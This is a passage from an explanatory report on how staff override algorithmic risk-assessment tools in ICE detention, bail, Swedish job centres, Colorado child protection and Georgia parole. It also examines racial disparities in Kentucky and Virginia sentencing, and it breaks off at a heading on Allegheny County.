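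Although the revision made the tool harsher in some ways, it also gave more weight to family and community ties, and the tool began to recommend release for people with low danger and medium flight risk. Supervisors had probably been overriding some recommendations because they considered them too strict. In February 2013, supervisors released 10 percent of people, although the tool recommended release for only 0.8 percent and left the decision to supervisors for another 20 percent.

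The next major revision came in February 2015, when ICE rewrote the flight score to match President Obama's new priorities for deportation. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and 9 were enough for a high flight risk. Most traffic offences, however, no longer added any points. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

In the published version of their study, Koulish and Calvo (2021) conclude that larger gaps in dissent led to harsher scoring in later versions of the tool. The January 2014 memo is strong evidence that overrides influenced that revision. The evidence from the 2015 revision is weaker, because the new priorities explain most of the change. In either case, a fall in dissent between 2012 and 2016 would not show that officers had come to trust the tool, because its recommendations had also moved closer to their decisions.

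### The end of release recommendations

The tool last recommended release on 5 June 2017, under President Trump. The political scientist David Hausman examined 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York office for a court case. The table, from *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), covers only people the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk.

| Year | People | Tool recommended release | Released or offered bond | Detained without bond |
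|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 85 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 215 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 30 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 58% |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 36 | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 97% |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 3 | 96% |

Supervisors detained 53 percent of these people without bond up to 5 June 2017 and 96 percent afterwards. The declaration attributes this increase to the change in the tool's recommendations, but part of it came before that change. In 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 people, all by 5 June, yet only 36 people were released or offered bond in the whole year. Supervisors must therefore have overridden at least 112 of the 148 recommendations, or 76 percent. The equivalent minimum for 2016 is 43 percent.

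Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, also report that New York officers began to dissent from the tool in February 2017, the month after Trump took office. In their view, the new rule made an existing practice official. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after June 2017 would attribute to the software a change that had already begun.

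In the New York figures, after the tool stopped recommending release, it left the decision to a supervisor for about 85 percent of these low-risk people, and supervisors detained nearly all of them. None of those detentions was an override, so recorded overrides would have become less frequent in these cases just as detention reached its highest level.

### What the sudden change shows about cause

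Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, separates the effect of the revision from the earlier trend using a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions just before and just after a change. The share of people released or offered bond dropped abruptly, from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. If officers had only been growing stricter since February, releases would have fallen gradually through June.

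Before the revision, officers overrode well over half of the release recommendations but almost none of the detention recommendations. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in over 90% of cases, and officers overrode it only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who proposed release.

The revision helps to show whether officers who accepted a detention recommendation were deferring to the tool or agreeing with it, because the recommendations changed suddenly while the people ICE arrested presumably stayed much the same. A study of overrides alone could not have shown this. Out of 1,000 people, officers and supervisors would have released about 100 under the old rules and about 50 under the new ones. The decision therefore depended on the tool's rules for about 50 people, but the comparison can't show whether the tool mattered for the 900 they would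 have detained under either set of rules.

As with other natural experiments, the estimate assumes that nothing else relevant changed on the same day. It also combines the effects of several changes, because ICE altered the flight scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds when it removed the release recommendation. Hausman could not separate the effects of the new scores and the new recommendations. His data did not include nationality or race.

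The estimate also does not show that officers trusted the tool's risk assessment. They may have read the revision as an instruction from management, or feared blame for releasing someone against a recommendation. ICE officers answer to supervisors, unlike the Kentucky judges in Albright's study, who also changed their decisions when the recommendations changed. Under either explanation, ICE's edits to the software changed who was detained, without a public change in the law.

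### ICE's explanation and the lawsuits

ICE said it removed the release recommendation to align its procedures with Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*. A spokesperson quoted in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* said that deportation officers always make the final decision, and that the tool could still recommend bond or leave the decision to an officer. In the New York data, the tool did still leave decisions to officers, but it last recommended bond on 13 February 2015.

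Officers' final authority is a weak safeguard if they almost never use it to release anyone. In July 2018, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested records of the change. In February 2020, it and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued ICE in *Velesaca v. Decker* over what they called a secret no-release policy in New York. Hausman wrote his declaration for this case.

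The two sides settled in March 2022. ICE agreed to make an individual decision about each person's custody, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reported that the terms were to last about three years.

In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered no one bond between January 2024 and February 2025. They put the detention rate at 99.8 percent, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Judge Alvin Hellerstein later ruled that ICE was violating the settlement, Newsday reported. He ordered the agency to comply and extended the monitoring until it did, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow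 the Law*.

### The tool's status in 2025 and 2026

ICE was still using the tool in the 2023 financial year, but the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that officers had skipped the assessment for 33 percent of detained people, according to HSToday, a trade publication. Completion ranged from under 25 percent in Denver to 100 percent in New York. New York's later detention rate suggests that officers can complete every assessment without seriously considering release.

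Over the 2022 and 2023 financial years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, or about 3 percent. The inspector general judged the written justification insufficient in 71 percent of a sample of these downward overrides. These figures exclude people without an assessment, so an office that skipped the tool could release many people without recording an override. The office that oversaw the tool had closed in January 2017, and ICE had not assigned the oversight to another office. ICE agreed in 2024 to strengthen oversight and write formal guidance.

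It is unclear whether officers still use the tool in 2026. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) find that ICE and the Department of Homeland Security have not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards for disclosing their use of AI.

The tool may also matter less now. The administration has a "mandatory detention" policy that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against and the Supreme Court may soon consider, according to Villagran (2026), in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*. An officer would have little room to release anyone whom ICE treats as subject to mandatory detention, even if that person's risk level were low. An analyst with decision logs from 2025 or 2026 would have to exclude those people before counting overrides, as with the compulsory investigations in Allegheny.

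## Judging whether overrides make decisions better

An override can improve a decision by one standard and make it worse by another. Suppose a job centre has one place left on a training course. The course would raise Anna's chance of finding work within six months from 30 to 32 percent, and Erik's from 50 to 65 percent. The tool ranks people by their risk of staying unemployed, so it recommends the course for Anna. The adviser overrides it and gives the place to Erik, who would benefit more from the course but has a lower risk of staying unemployed.

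The adviser was wrong if the aim is to predict who will stay unemployed, because Anna is at greater risk, but right if the aim is to choose the most useful action, because the course helps Erik far more. If the law reserves courses for people with less than a 40 percent chance of finding work, the adviser broke the law, however much Erik gains. An analyst should choose the standard before looking at the results, preferably from the law or the agency's written aims, to avoid the temptation to pick one that makes the staff or the tool look good.

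### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Even with a clear measure of a good decision, some outcomes are usually missing because the decision determines which ones anyone can observe. Suppose a tool advises judges to detain 200 people before trial. The judges release 120 of them, and 24 of the 120 fail to appear in court. The other 80 are detained, so no one can observe whether they would have appeared if released.

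Releasing all 200 would have led to 24 failures to appear (12 percent) if none of those 80 would have failed, and 104 (52 percent) if all of them would have. The data are compatible with any figure in between. The tool's advice looks far too harsh if the rate is 12 percent but sensible if it is 52 percent, in which case the judges also seem to have been good at picking the safer people to release.

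The range narrows if chance decides which judge each person gets. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each handled 100 of the 200 people, assigned only by the day of their arrest. The two groups should then be about equally risky.

| | People | Released | Failed to appear | Failure rate among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 100 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Lenient judge | 100 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
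| Both | 200 | 120 | 24 | 20% |

The lenient judge's group has only 20 missing outcomes, so if everyone in it were released, between 20 and 40 percent would fail. The strict judge's group is about equally risky, so the same range applies to all 200 people. This range is half as wide as the original, and the analyst has assumed nothing about how the judges choose whom to release.

To get a single figure, the analyst has to extrapolate. The failure rate rose by 15 percentage points as the release rate went from 40 to 80 percent. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would rise another 7.5 points, to 32.5 percent, at a release rate of 100 percent. This estimate is more trustworthy when some judges release nearly everyone, because the analyst then extrapolates over a shorter range. A real analysis also needs many judges and thousands of cases, since two groups of 100 people could easily differ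 by chance.

In probation and child protection, the agency can often observe the outcome whatever the worker decides, but the decision itself may have changed that outcome. In the federal studies, for example, closer supervision may have had this effect.

### Bail judges and a single legal aim

Bail decisions are a good place to test overrides because the law gives judges one aim. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only facts about a defendant that bear on the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges sentencing people after a conviction may have several aims, which would make the same test much harder to interpret.

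The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and current charges. It recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases. Judges released 54 percent of the people the tool recommended detaining, and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The court sat around the clock and judges rotated through its shifts, so among people arrested at the same time, chance largely determined who got which judge.

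The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or get arrested. The tool would have released the 80 with the lowest scores. If 12 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's overrides led to two more such cases. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking but releases more people than it recommends would get the same result as the tool, because the comparison holds the number of releases constant.

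Some of the people the tool would have released were in jail, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers estimated them by extrapolating, as in the example with two judges. They took everyone at or below a given score, compared judges who released different shares of that group, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for other scores.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool (standard error 6.1) and 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 more offences a year. The version of the study published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same 90 and 10 percent.

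These results depend on the extrapolation. If the researchers had used only the best and worst cases for the people in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. But several other ways of extrapolating gave similar results, from 87 to 98 percent.

The researchers also estimate that 69 percent of the judges would have done better by releasing people at random, but this is much less certain. The standard error is 14.1, and other versions of the analysis gave figures from 41 to 92 percent. Money bail also seems to explain much of the result. Judges set it in about 47 percent of cases, although the tool never recommends it, and who goes free then depends partly on who can pay. When the researchers counted only people released without money bail, the share of judges who did worse than chance fell to 8 percent, though nearly all judges still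 did worse than the tool.

### What set the better judges apart

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so the differences between judges were not just luck. To find out what distinguished better judges from weaker ones, the researchers put those with at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the tool in the weaker group and everyone else in the better group.

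The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the weaker ones, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. The two groups did not clearly differ in experience, gender, political affiliation or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though the margin of error is wide. An analyst could not have told the two groups apart from an ordinary decision log, which shows how often each judge overrides the tool and for whom.

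The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the tool lacked. The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, then compared its predictions with the real decisions. The better judges' decisions were better than those the model predicted for them, and the weaker judges' decisions were worse. The better judges may have learned something useful at the hearing, for example from a defence lawyer's account of the defendant's ties to the community. This is an inference from the results, because the data don't record what anyone noticed.

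There is more direct evidence that one kind of case misled the weaker judges. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed after such cases. The researchers found no clear change in misconduct among the people judges released afterward, so the extra caution probably had little benefit.

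### Need and benefit in Swedish job centres

Sweden's Public Employment Service wants its programmes to reach the people least likely to find work on their own and to raise employment as much as possible. These aims can conflict, as they did for Anna and Erik. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) examined whether caseworkers come closer to either aim when they override the service's algorithm.

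The algorithm uses 26 facts about a jobseeker to estimate their chance of finding work within six months without help. It recommends either independent job search or a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score. Jobseekers book a time for a remote meeting without knowing who will take it, so their match with a caseworker is almost random. The study covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. On average, caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5 percent of cases.

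To measure how well programmes reached the people who needed them, Rambjer reconstructed what the algorithm would have chosen in each caseworker's place. If a caseworker left 85 percent of jobseekers to search alone, the algorithm's equivalent choice was the 85 percent with the highest scores. Rambjer then compared the share of each group that found full-time work within six months. A higher share means that more of the people left to search alone could manage it, so more programme places went to people who needed them. Some of the people the algorithm would have left to search alone had gone into a programme, so Rambjer used the method from the bail study to estimate their outcomes had they not.

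By this measure, only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The employment rate among people caseworkers left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than among those the algorithm would have left to search alone. According to the paper's table, the caseworkers' rate was about 0.5 points higher than random assignment would have produced, but a sentence in the text gives it as lower.

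The agency's managers had also reduced the algorithm's advantage over random assignment, from 2.8 to 1.8 points, by applying cut-offs that changed with the length of unemployment. This rule reduced accuracy almost as much as the caseworkers' departures from it did.

Measuring benefit is harder, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a programme. Rambjer compared jobseekers who happened to get caseworkers with high and low rates of departing from the algorithm. An average caseworker reduced the share of people in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points compared with one who always followed the algorithm. After 12 months the estimated gap was about half as large and could be due to chance, but earnings over the year were still about 3 percent lower. Programmes take time away from job hunting, so the caseworkers' decisions might look better over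 a longer follow-up. Rambjer assumes that caseworkers who depart more often do not differ in other ways that affect employment, such as their skill at choosing between programmes.

### What the caseworkers knew

Caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommendation for the job search assistance programme. For people whom they then left to search alone, the table compares the employment rate within six months with the estimated average for all jobseekers searching alone, which was about 56 percent.

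| Caseworker's reason | People | Difference from average, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Already had some work or would soon start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Likely to find work without help | 502 | +6.8 |
| Sat on the board of a company, so not eligible | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

A job that starts next month is similar to Meehl's broken leg, because it is almost conclusive evidence and may be missing from the algorithm's data. Caseworkers' general impression that someone would find work also had some value. But people who declined a programme rarely found full-time work. Letting them refuse may have respected their wishes, but it left many people who needed help without it.

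Rambjer concludes that poor prediction alone is unlikely to explain the caseworkers' results, and that they were probably pursuing other aims. They may have tried to choose people who would benefit from a programme but been bad at identifying them. The table gives some support to the idea that they had other aims, but it covers only one kind of override, and caseworkers may have predicted less well when they did not have to give a reason.

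The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of Swedish-born people. Rambjer estimates that a gap of about 7 percentage points remained after accounting for immigrants' lower chances of finding work. Caseworkers put 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of Swedish-born people into programmes, so they narrowed the gap mainly by adding Swedish-born people.

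Rambjer reports that departures from the algorithm lowered employment among natives and left it unchanged among immigrants. The claim about immigrants is too strong, because the estimates for them are too imprecise to rule out an effect. After six months, the estimated effect is negative for both groups and smaller for immigrants, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. After 12 months, the estimate for immigrants is positive, but that could also be due to chance.

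### Child injuries with and without a score

*Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills, mainly tests whether staff decide better with a tool than without one, whereas the bail and job-centre studies test whether staff improve on a tool. It reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about six workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a random group of families, they could open a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The system withheld the score for the other families.

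The trial included 4,681 children. Families who came back to the agency's attention stayed in their original group, so the researchers could follow the effects over many months. In the Douglas County trial, by contrast, the same family could be assigned to a team that had the score for one report and to a team without it for the next.

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which captured any injury that brought a child to hospital, whether or not anyone had investigated the family. Among the 3,431 children referred in the first year, those in the comparison group averaged 0.21 later hospital visits for injuries. Children whose teams could open the score averaged 0.06 fewer, a 29 percent reduction.

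The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 percent to one of about 51 percent, so the score probably helped, but how much is uncertain. The researchers had not planned to limit the hospital analysis to the first year, although they report that the main result also holds for the full sample. The score had no effect on visits for cancer or COVID, which makes it less likely that visits fell because families were avoiding hospitals for fear of another report.

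Teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, rather than by following the score. They investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they could see the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams could see the score, compared with 6 percent when teams could not. The investigators did not see the score, so the increase probably reflects which children the teams had chosen.

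The teams' notes suggest how the score helped. With a score available, workers more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words comparing the new report with the past. These changes were modest, at around 4 percentage points each, so they are only suggestive. The score summarised a long family history in one number, which may have left workers more time to consider the allegation. The reduction in harm was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

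### Would the score have done better alone?

No group of families in the trial had decisions made by the score alone, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. The researchers therefore had to estimate what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They started with the decisions that teams had made without the score, and dealt with each child as follows:

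1. If the team's decision matched the rule, they used the child's real outcome.
2. If the team investigated a child whom the rule would have passed over, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
3. If the team passed over a child whom the rule would have picked, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

The second assumption favours the rule, since some of those investigations presumably protected children. Yet if investigations have effects of a realistic size, average harm was lower when teams worked with the score than in this best case for the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is a reason to doubt that the county would gain much by basing decisions on the score alone, but it doesn't prove that the teams made better decisions.

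The trial also provides evidence about decisions to treat a case as less risky than its score, which most decision logs cannot. The researchers measured later harm with an index of hospital visits. When teams had no score, uninvestigated children who would have scored 20 had later harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Teams that could see the score left about as many of these children uninvestigated, but harm among them was 0.44 standard deviations lower than among those passed over without a score (p = 0.07). Across high scores in general, the children whom teams passed over after seeing the score suffered little more harm than average. Workers who knew a score was high and still closed the report usually seem to have had good reasons.

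### When an override changes the outcome

Parole officers in Georgia make a different kind of decision, because the supervision they choose may itself prevent crime. Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied these officers. Assamidanov was an economist at Claremont Graduate University, and Powell directed strategic planning and analysis at the state agency that supervises parolees. The parole records came from that agency, and records of arrests over the following three years came from the state's criminal history database.

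Their main estimate is that the rearrest rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower among people whom officers moved to stricter supervision. This estimate combines two rather different groups. The table gives the unadjusted rearrest rates for people with scores next to a cut-off.

| Level the tool recommended | Officer followed it | Officer raised it | Officer lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | – |
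| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialised | 68.1% | – | 66.6% |

The difference is 7 points for people moved up from high to specialised supervision. For those moved up from standard to high, it is less than 3 points, which could be due to chance. The paper also contains mistakes. One table lists 1,254 upward and 941 downward overrides, while another reverses the two numbers.

People whom officers moved to a lower level were rearrested about as often as similar people whose level stayed the same. After all the adjustments, their rearrest rate was 1.1 percentage points lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher. If lighter supervision made no difference, these overrides saved officers' time without reducing public safety. But officers chose whom to move, and they may have picked people who were already doing well. In that case, lighter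 supervision could have led to some extra arrests that the comparison doesn't show.

Even if stricter supervision did prevent crime, this would not show that officers had spotted dangerous people whom the tool missed. If closer supervision reduced everyone's chance of rearrest by 6 percentage points, officers who chose people at random would get the same improvement as officers with excellent judgment. To test officers' judgment, an analyst would have to compare the people they chose with randomly chosen people who received the same supervision. In US federal probation, people whom officers moved to a higher risk level were rearrested about as often as those whose level they left unchanged, so those overrides show no sign of better prediction either.

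### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement between studies arises because they compared different things. Suppose workers alone make 25 mistakes in 100 cases, workers with a tool make 20, and the tool alone would make 17. A trial that gave the tool to only some workers would correctly find that it reduced mistakes, and a study that compared the decisions of workers who had the tool with the tool's own would also be correct in finding that their overrides added mistakes.

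| Setting | Main comparison | What staff knew that the tool did not | Is the outcome what the tool predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, US city | Judges with the tool against the tool alone | What they heard at the bail hearing | Largely |
| Job centres, Sweden | Caseworkers with the tool against the tool alone | What jobseekers told them in a meeting | Yes for need, no for benefit |
| Child protection, Colorado | Teams with the tool against teams without it | The new allegation | No, it predicts removal from home |
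| Parole, Georgia | Overridden cases against other cases | Officers' knowledge of the parolee | Yes, but supervision may change it |

The Colorado trial therefore does not contradict the bail study. Only the trial's estimate for a rule based on the score alone addresses the bail study's question, and that estimate is too imprecise to answer it.

The remaining difference may come from how much useful information the tool leaves out. In Colorado, the score omits the allegation, which prompted the report and differs in every case, so workers always have something important to add. The bail tool already uses the current charges and the criminal record, so what a judge adds is often an impression from a brief hearing. A minority of judges apparently made good use of that extra information. Evidence from Allegheny County fits this explanation. A technical fault there left some families' history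 out of the score, and screeners often investigated those families.

But extra information does not guarantee better decisions. Swedish caseworkers knew about job offers that strongly predicted employment, yet their decisions overall were still worse than the algorithm's. They may have used the information well in some cases but lost the gain through worse decisions in others. Colorado's workers also had to agree on decisions as a team, which could have filtered out some individual mistakes. None of these studies varied only the amount of information or only the size of the team, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

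The results also depend on which outcome researchers use to judge decisions. A tool has an advantage when they judge it by the outcome it was built to predict, as in the bail study. In Colorado, researchers judged the tool by injuries, although its developers had trained it to predict removal from home. The choice of outcome can't fully explain the results, however, because the Swedish caseworkers also did worse on total employment, which the algorithm was not designed to maximise.

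The direction of overrides affects some of the results more than others. Swedish caseworkers moved about 11,000 people into programmes against the algorithm's advice and about 6,500 out of them. Programmes delay job hunting, so counting jobs after six months makes most of these overrides look worse. Rambjer estimates that this explains less than half of the fall in employment, and that the rest comes from whom the caseworkers chose. In the bail study, direction can't explain the result, because the researchers compared judges and the tool at the same release rate. In Georgia it could explain a great deal, because raising a person's risk level adds supervision and lowering it reduces supervision.

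## Checking whether overrides treat groups differently

Overrides can improve decisions on average and still treat one group worse than another. To test for this, an analyst compares how often staff override the same score in different groups, then compares what happened to the people whose levels they changed.

### Override rates at the same score

The invented table covers 2,000 people who started below the high level, so staff could have raised any of them.

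| Score | Group A | Raised | Rate | Group B | Raised | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 750 | 90 | 12% | 400 | 64 | 16% |
| Medium | 250 | 10 | 4% | 600 | 36 | 6% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

At both scores, staff raised people in Group B more often than people in Group A. The overall rates match, at 10 percent of each group, only because more of Group B start at medium, where staff seldom raise anyone. If Group B had Group A's mix of scores, staff would have raised 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 6 = 13.5 percent of them. The adjusted gap is 3.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 6.8, so even with 2,000 cases, it is barely distinguishable from chance.

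Raw override rates can also exaggerate a difference between groups. US federal probation officers override white people's risk levels more often than Black people's, but much of that gap may come from differences in the types of offence.

Upward and downward overrides need separate tables, since two groups would have the same combined rate if staff raised one group's risk levels as often as they lowered the other's. The analyst should also compare exact scores where possible, because one group's scores may cluster just below a cut-off.

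Equal override rates at the same score can still be unfair if the score is less accurate for one group. Suppose a tool rates 100 people in each group as high risk, and 20 of these ratings are too high in Group A and 40 in Group B. This could happen if police patrol Group B's neighbourhoods more heavily, so that arrest records overstate the risk of people in that group. A worker who corrected every error would lower the ratings of 20 people in Group A and 40 in Group B. Lowering only 20 in each group would make the override rates equal but leave at least 20 people in Group B rated too high.

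There is evidence that scores can be unequal in this way. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates that a machine-learning tool for New York City's bail courts would recommend release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again. The tool's training data did not include race. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) explain that such a gap arises when the facts a tool does use differ systematically between white and Black defendants with the same true risk.

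### Outcomes after an override

Reoffending rates can help show whether staff need less evidence to raise people's risk levels in one group than in another. Suppose staff raised the levels of 100 people in each group, and 30 in Group A committed a new offence but 15 in Group B did. Staff seem to have raised levels in Group B on weaker evidence. If people whose levels staff lowered reoffend more often in one group, staff were probably more lenient towards that group.

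This test can mislead because it compares averages. Suppose staff raise the risk level of everyone they think has at least a 15 percent chance of reoffending, whatever the group. If Group A includes some people with a 60 percent risk and Group B doesn't, the people whose level staff raise will reoffend more often on average in Group A, although staff used the same standard for both. To test for different standards, the analyst should compare the people whom staff only just decided to raise. The analyst can't identify them from a log, but if cases are assigned to workers at random, the analyst can compare strict and lenient workers. The extra people whom the strict workers raise are likely to be the borderline cases.

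Random assignment also helps with missing outcomes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the nearly random assignment of judges to cases in New York City to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants, including those who stayed in jail. They attribute two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to judges treating white and Black defendants of equal risk differently, and the rest to differences in risk.

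### Kentucky's bail judges

Kentucky's June 2011 law recommended release without money bail for all defendants the state's checklist rated low or moderate risk, about 90 percent of the total. Before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32 percent of cases. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so an override always meant a harsher decision. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the court officer on the phone a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

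Judges overrode the algorithm more often than they followed it. The median judge released 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*.

Albright examined the effect by race in the March 2024 version of her study. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail about equally often. Afterwards, white defendants received it about 10 percentage points more often than Black defendants, although the recommendation was the same for both groups.

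To separate the law's effect from other changes over time, she subtracted the change among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. By this estimate, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. In a model of both groups together, the difference is 8.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 15.

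Even if judges had never overridden the tool, Black defendants would have received lenient bail less often than white defendants. Black defendants had an average score of 6.4 and white defendants 5.3, partly because more Black defendants had missed court dates or had earlier felony convictions. If judges had followed every recommendation and set money bail for everyone else, the gap would have been 3.3 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 9.3.

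A statewide gap like this can arise even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose a rural judge handles 900 white and 50 Black defendants with a release recommendation, and overrides the recommendation for 40 percent of each group. A city judge handles 100 white and 150 Black defendants with the same recommendation, and overrides it for 70 percent of each group. Together they override 43 percent of the recommendations for white defendants and 62.5 percent of those for Black defendants.

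Most of the Kentucky gap seems to have arisen this way. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Black people make up less than 5 percent of defendants in more than half of Kentucky's counties and more than 30 percent in a handful. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher increased lenient bail by about 4 percentage points less.

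Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to protect them less from public criticism. This is plausible but unproven. The link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether the county is rural, so something else about cities could explain the link.

The evidence that individual judges treated defendants equally is also limited, because the estimate for the remaining quarter of the gap is too imprecise to rule out unequal treatment by the same judge. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that a 2019 paper by Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. The main results in Albright's April 2025 version no longer cover race. That version also lowers the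 estimated overall increase in lenient bail near the cut-off from 50 percent to between 30 and 40 percent.

### Young and Black defendants in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the state's sentencing guidelines would normally recommend jail or prison. It was meant to divert the lowest-risk quarter to probation or another lighter sentence. If someone scores below the cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommends a lighter sentence.

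In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges followed only 44 percent of the tool's recommendations to divert people. The judges also diverted 16 percent of the people above the cut-off, for whom the tool had not recommended diversion.

Judges disagreed with the tool most clearly about age. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult adds 9. Yet among people with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges diverted those under 23 about 6 to 7 percentage points more often than older defendants.

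After the tool arrived, the chance of jail or prison for people under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase was 15 points in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation. Judges' overrides therefore spared many young people from jail or prison.

Young people reoffend more often, so these overrides look like mistakes if the only aim is to predict new crimes. They would probably count as favouritism under the outcome test. Stevenson and Doleac argue that judges had another aim, since courts have long regarded young people as less to blame for their crimes. Reoffending rates can't settle whether this unequal treatment is justified, because that is a legal question.

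The racial difference is harder to justify. The next table converts coefficients from the online appendix to Stevenson and Doleac (2023) into approximate differences in sentence length. Each row adds one control to those in the rows above, and all rows also adjust for sex, employment and marital status.

| Held constant | Black defendants | Defendants under 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 27% longer | 25% shorter |
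| Guideline sentence | 15% longer | 24% shorter |
| Judge | 12% longer | 23% shorter |
| A second estimate of risk | 13% longer | 23% shorter |

In Kentucky, most of the racial difference disappeared when Albright accounted for which judge heard the case. In Virginia, accounting for the judge reduces the difference only from 15 to 12 percent, so most of it is between Black and white defendants who appear before the same judge. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence in advance, so this doesn't prove that the judges were responsible.

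Stevenson and Doleac's second estimate of risk, built from more detailed data that include race, helps check whether judges were responding to real differences in risk that the official score missed. Using it barely changes the result. But the check is weak because the second estimate's AUC is only 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the official score. Judges or prosecutors could still have known something relevant that neither measure captured.

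Despite these differences at the same score, Stevenson and Doleac found no clear statewide change in racial disparities after the tool was introduced, though they could not rule out an increase of up to 12 percent in Black defendants' relative sentence length. Among the judges who seemed to respond most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences became about 17 percent longer relative to white defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores.

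Another Virginia study, of more than 50,000 convictions, found that the tool's recommendations made low-risk people 16 percent more likely to avoid jail or prison for drug crimes and 6 percent more likely for theft. According to the headline of Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), racial bias persisted.

### Hotline screeners in Allegheny County

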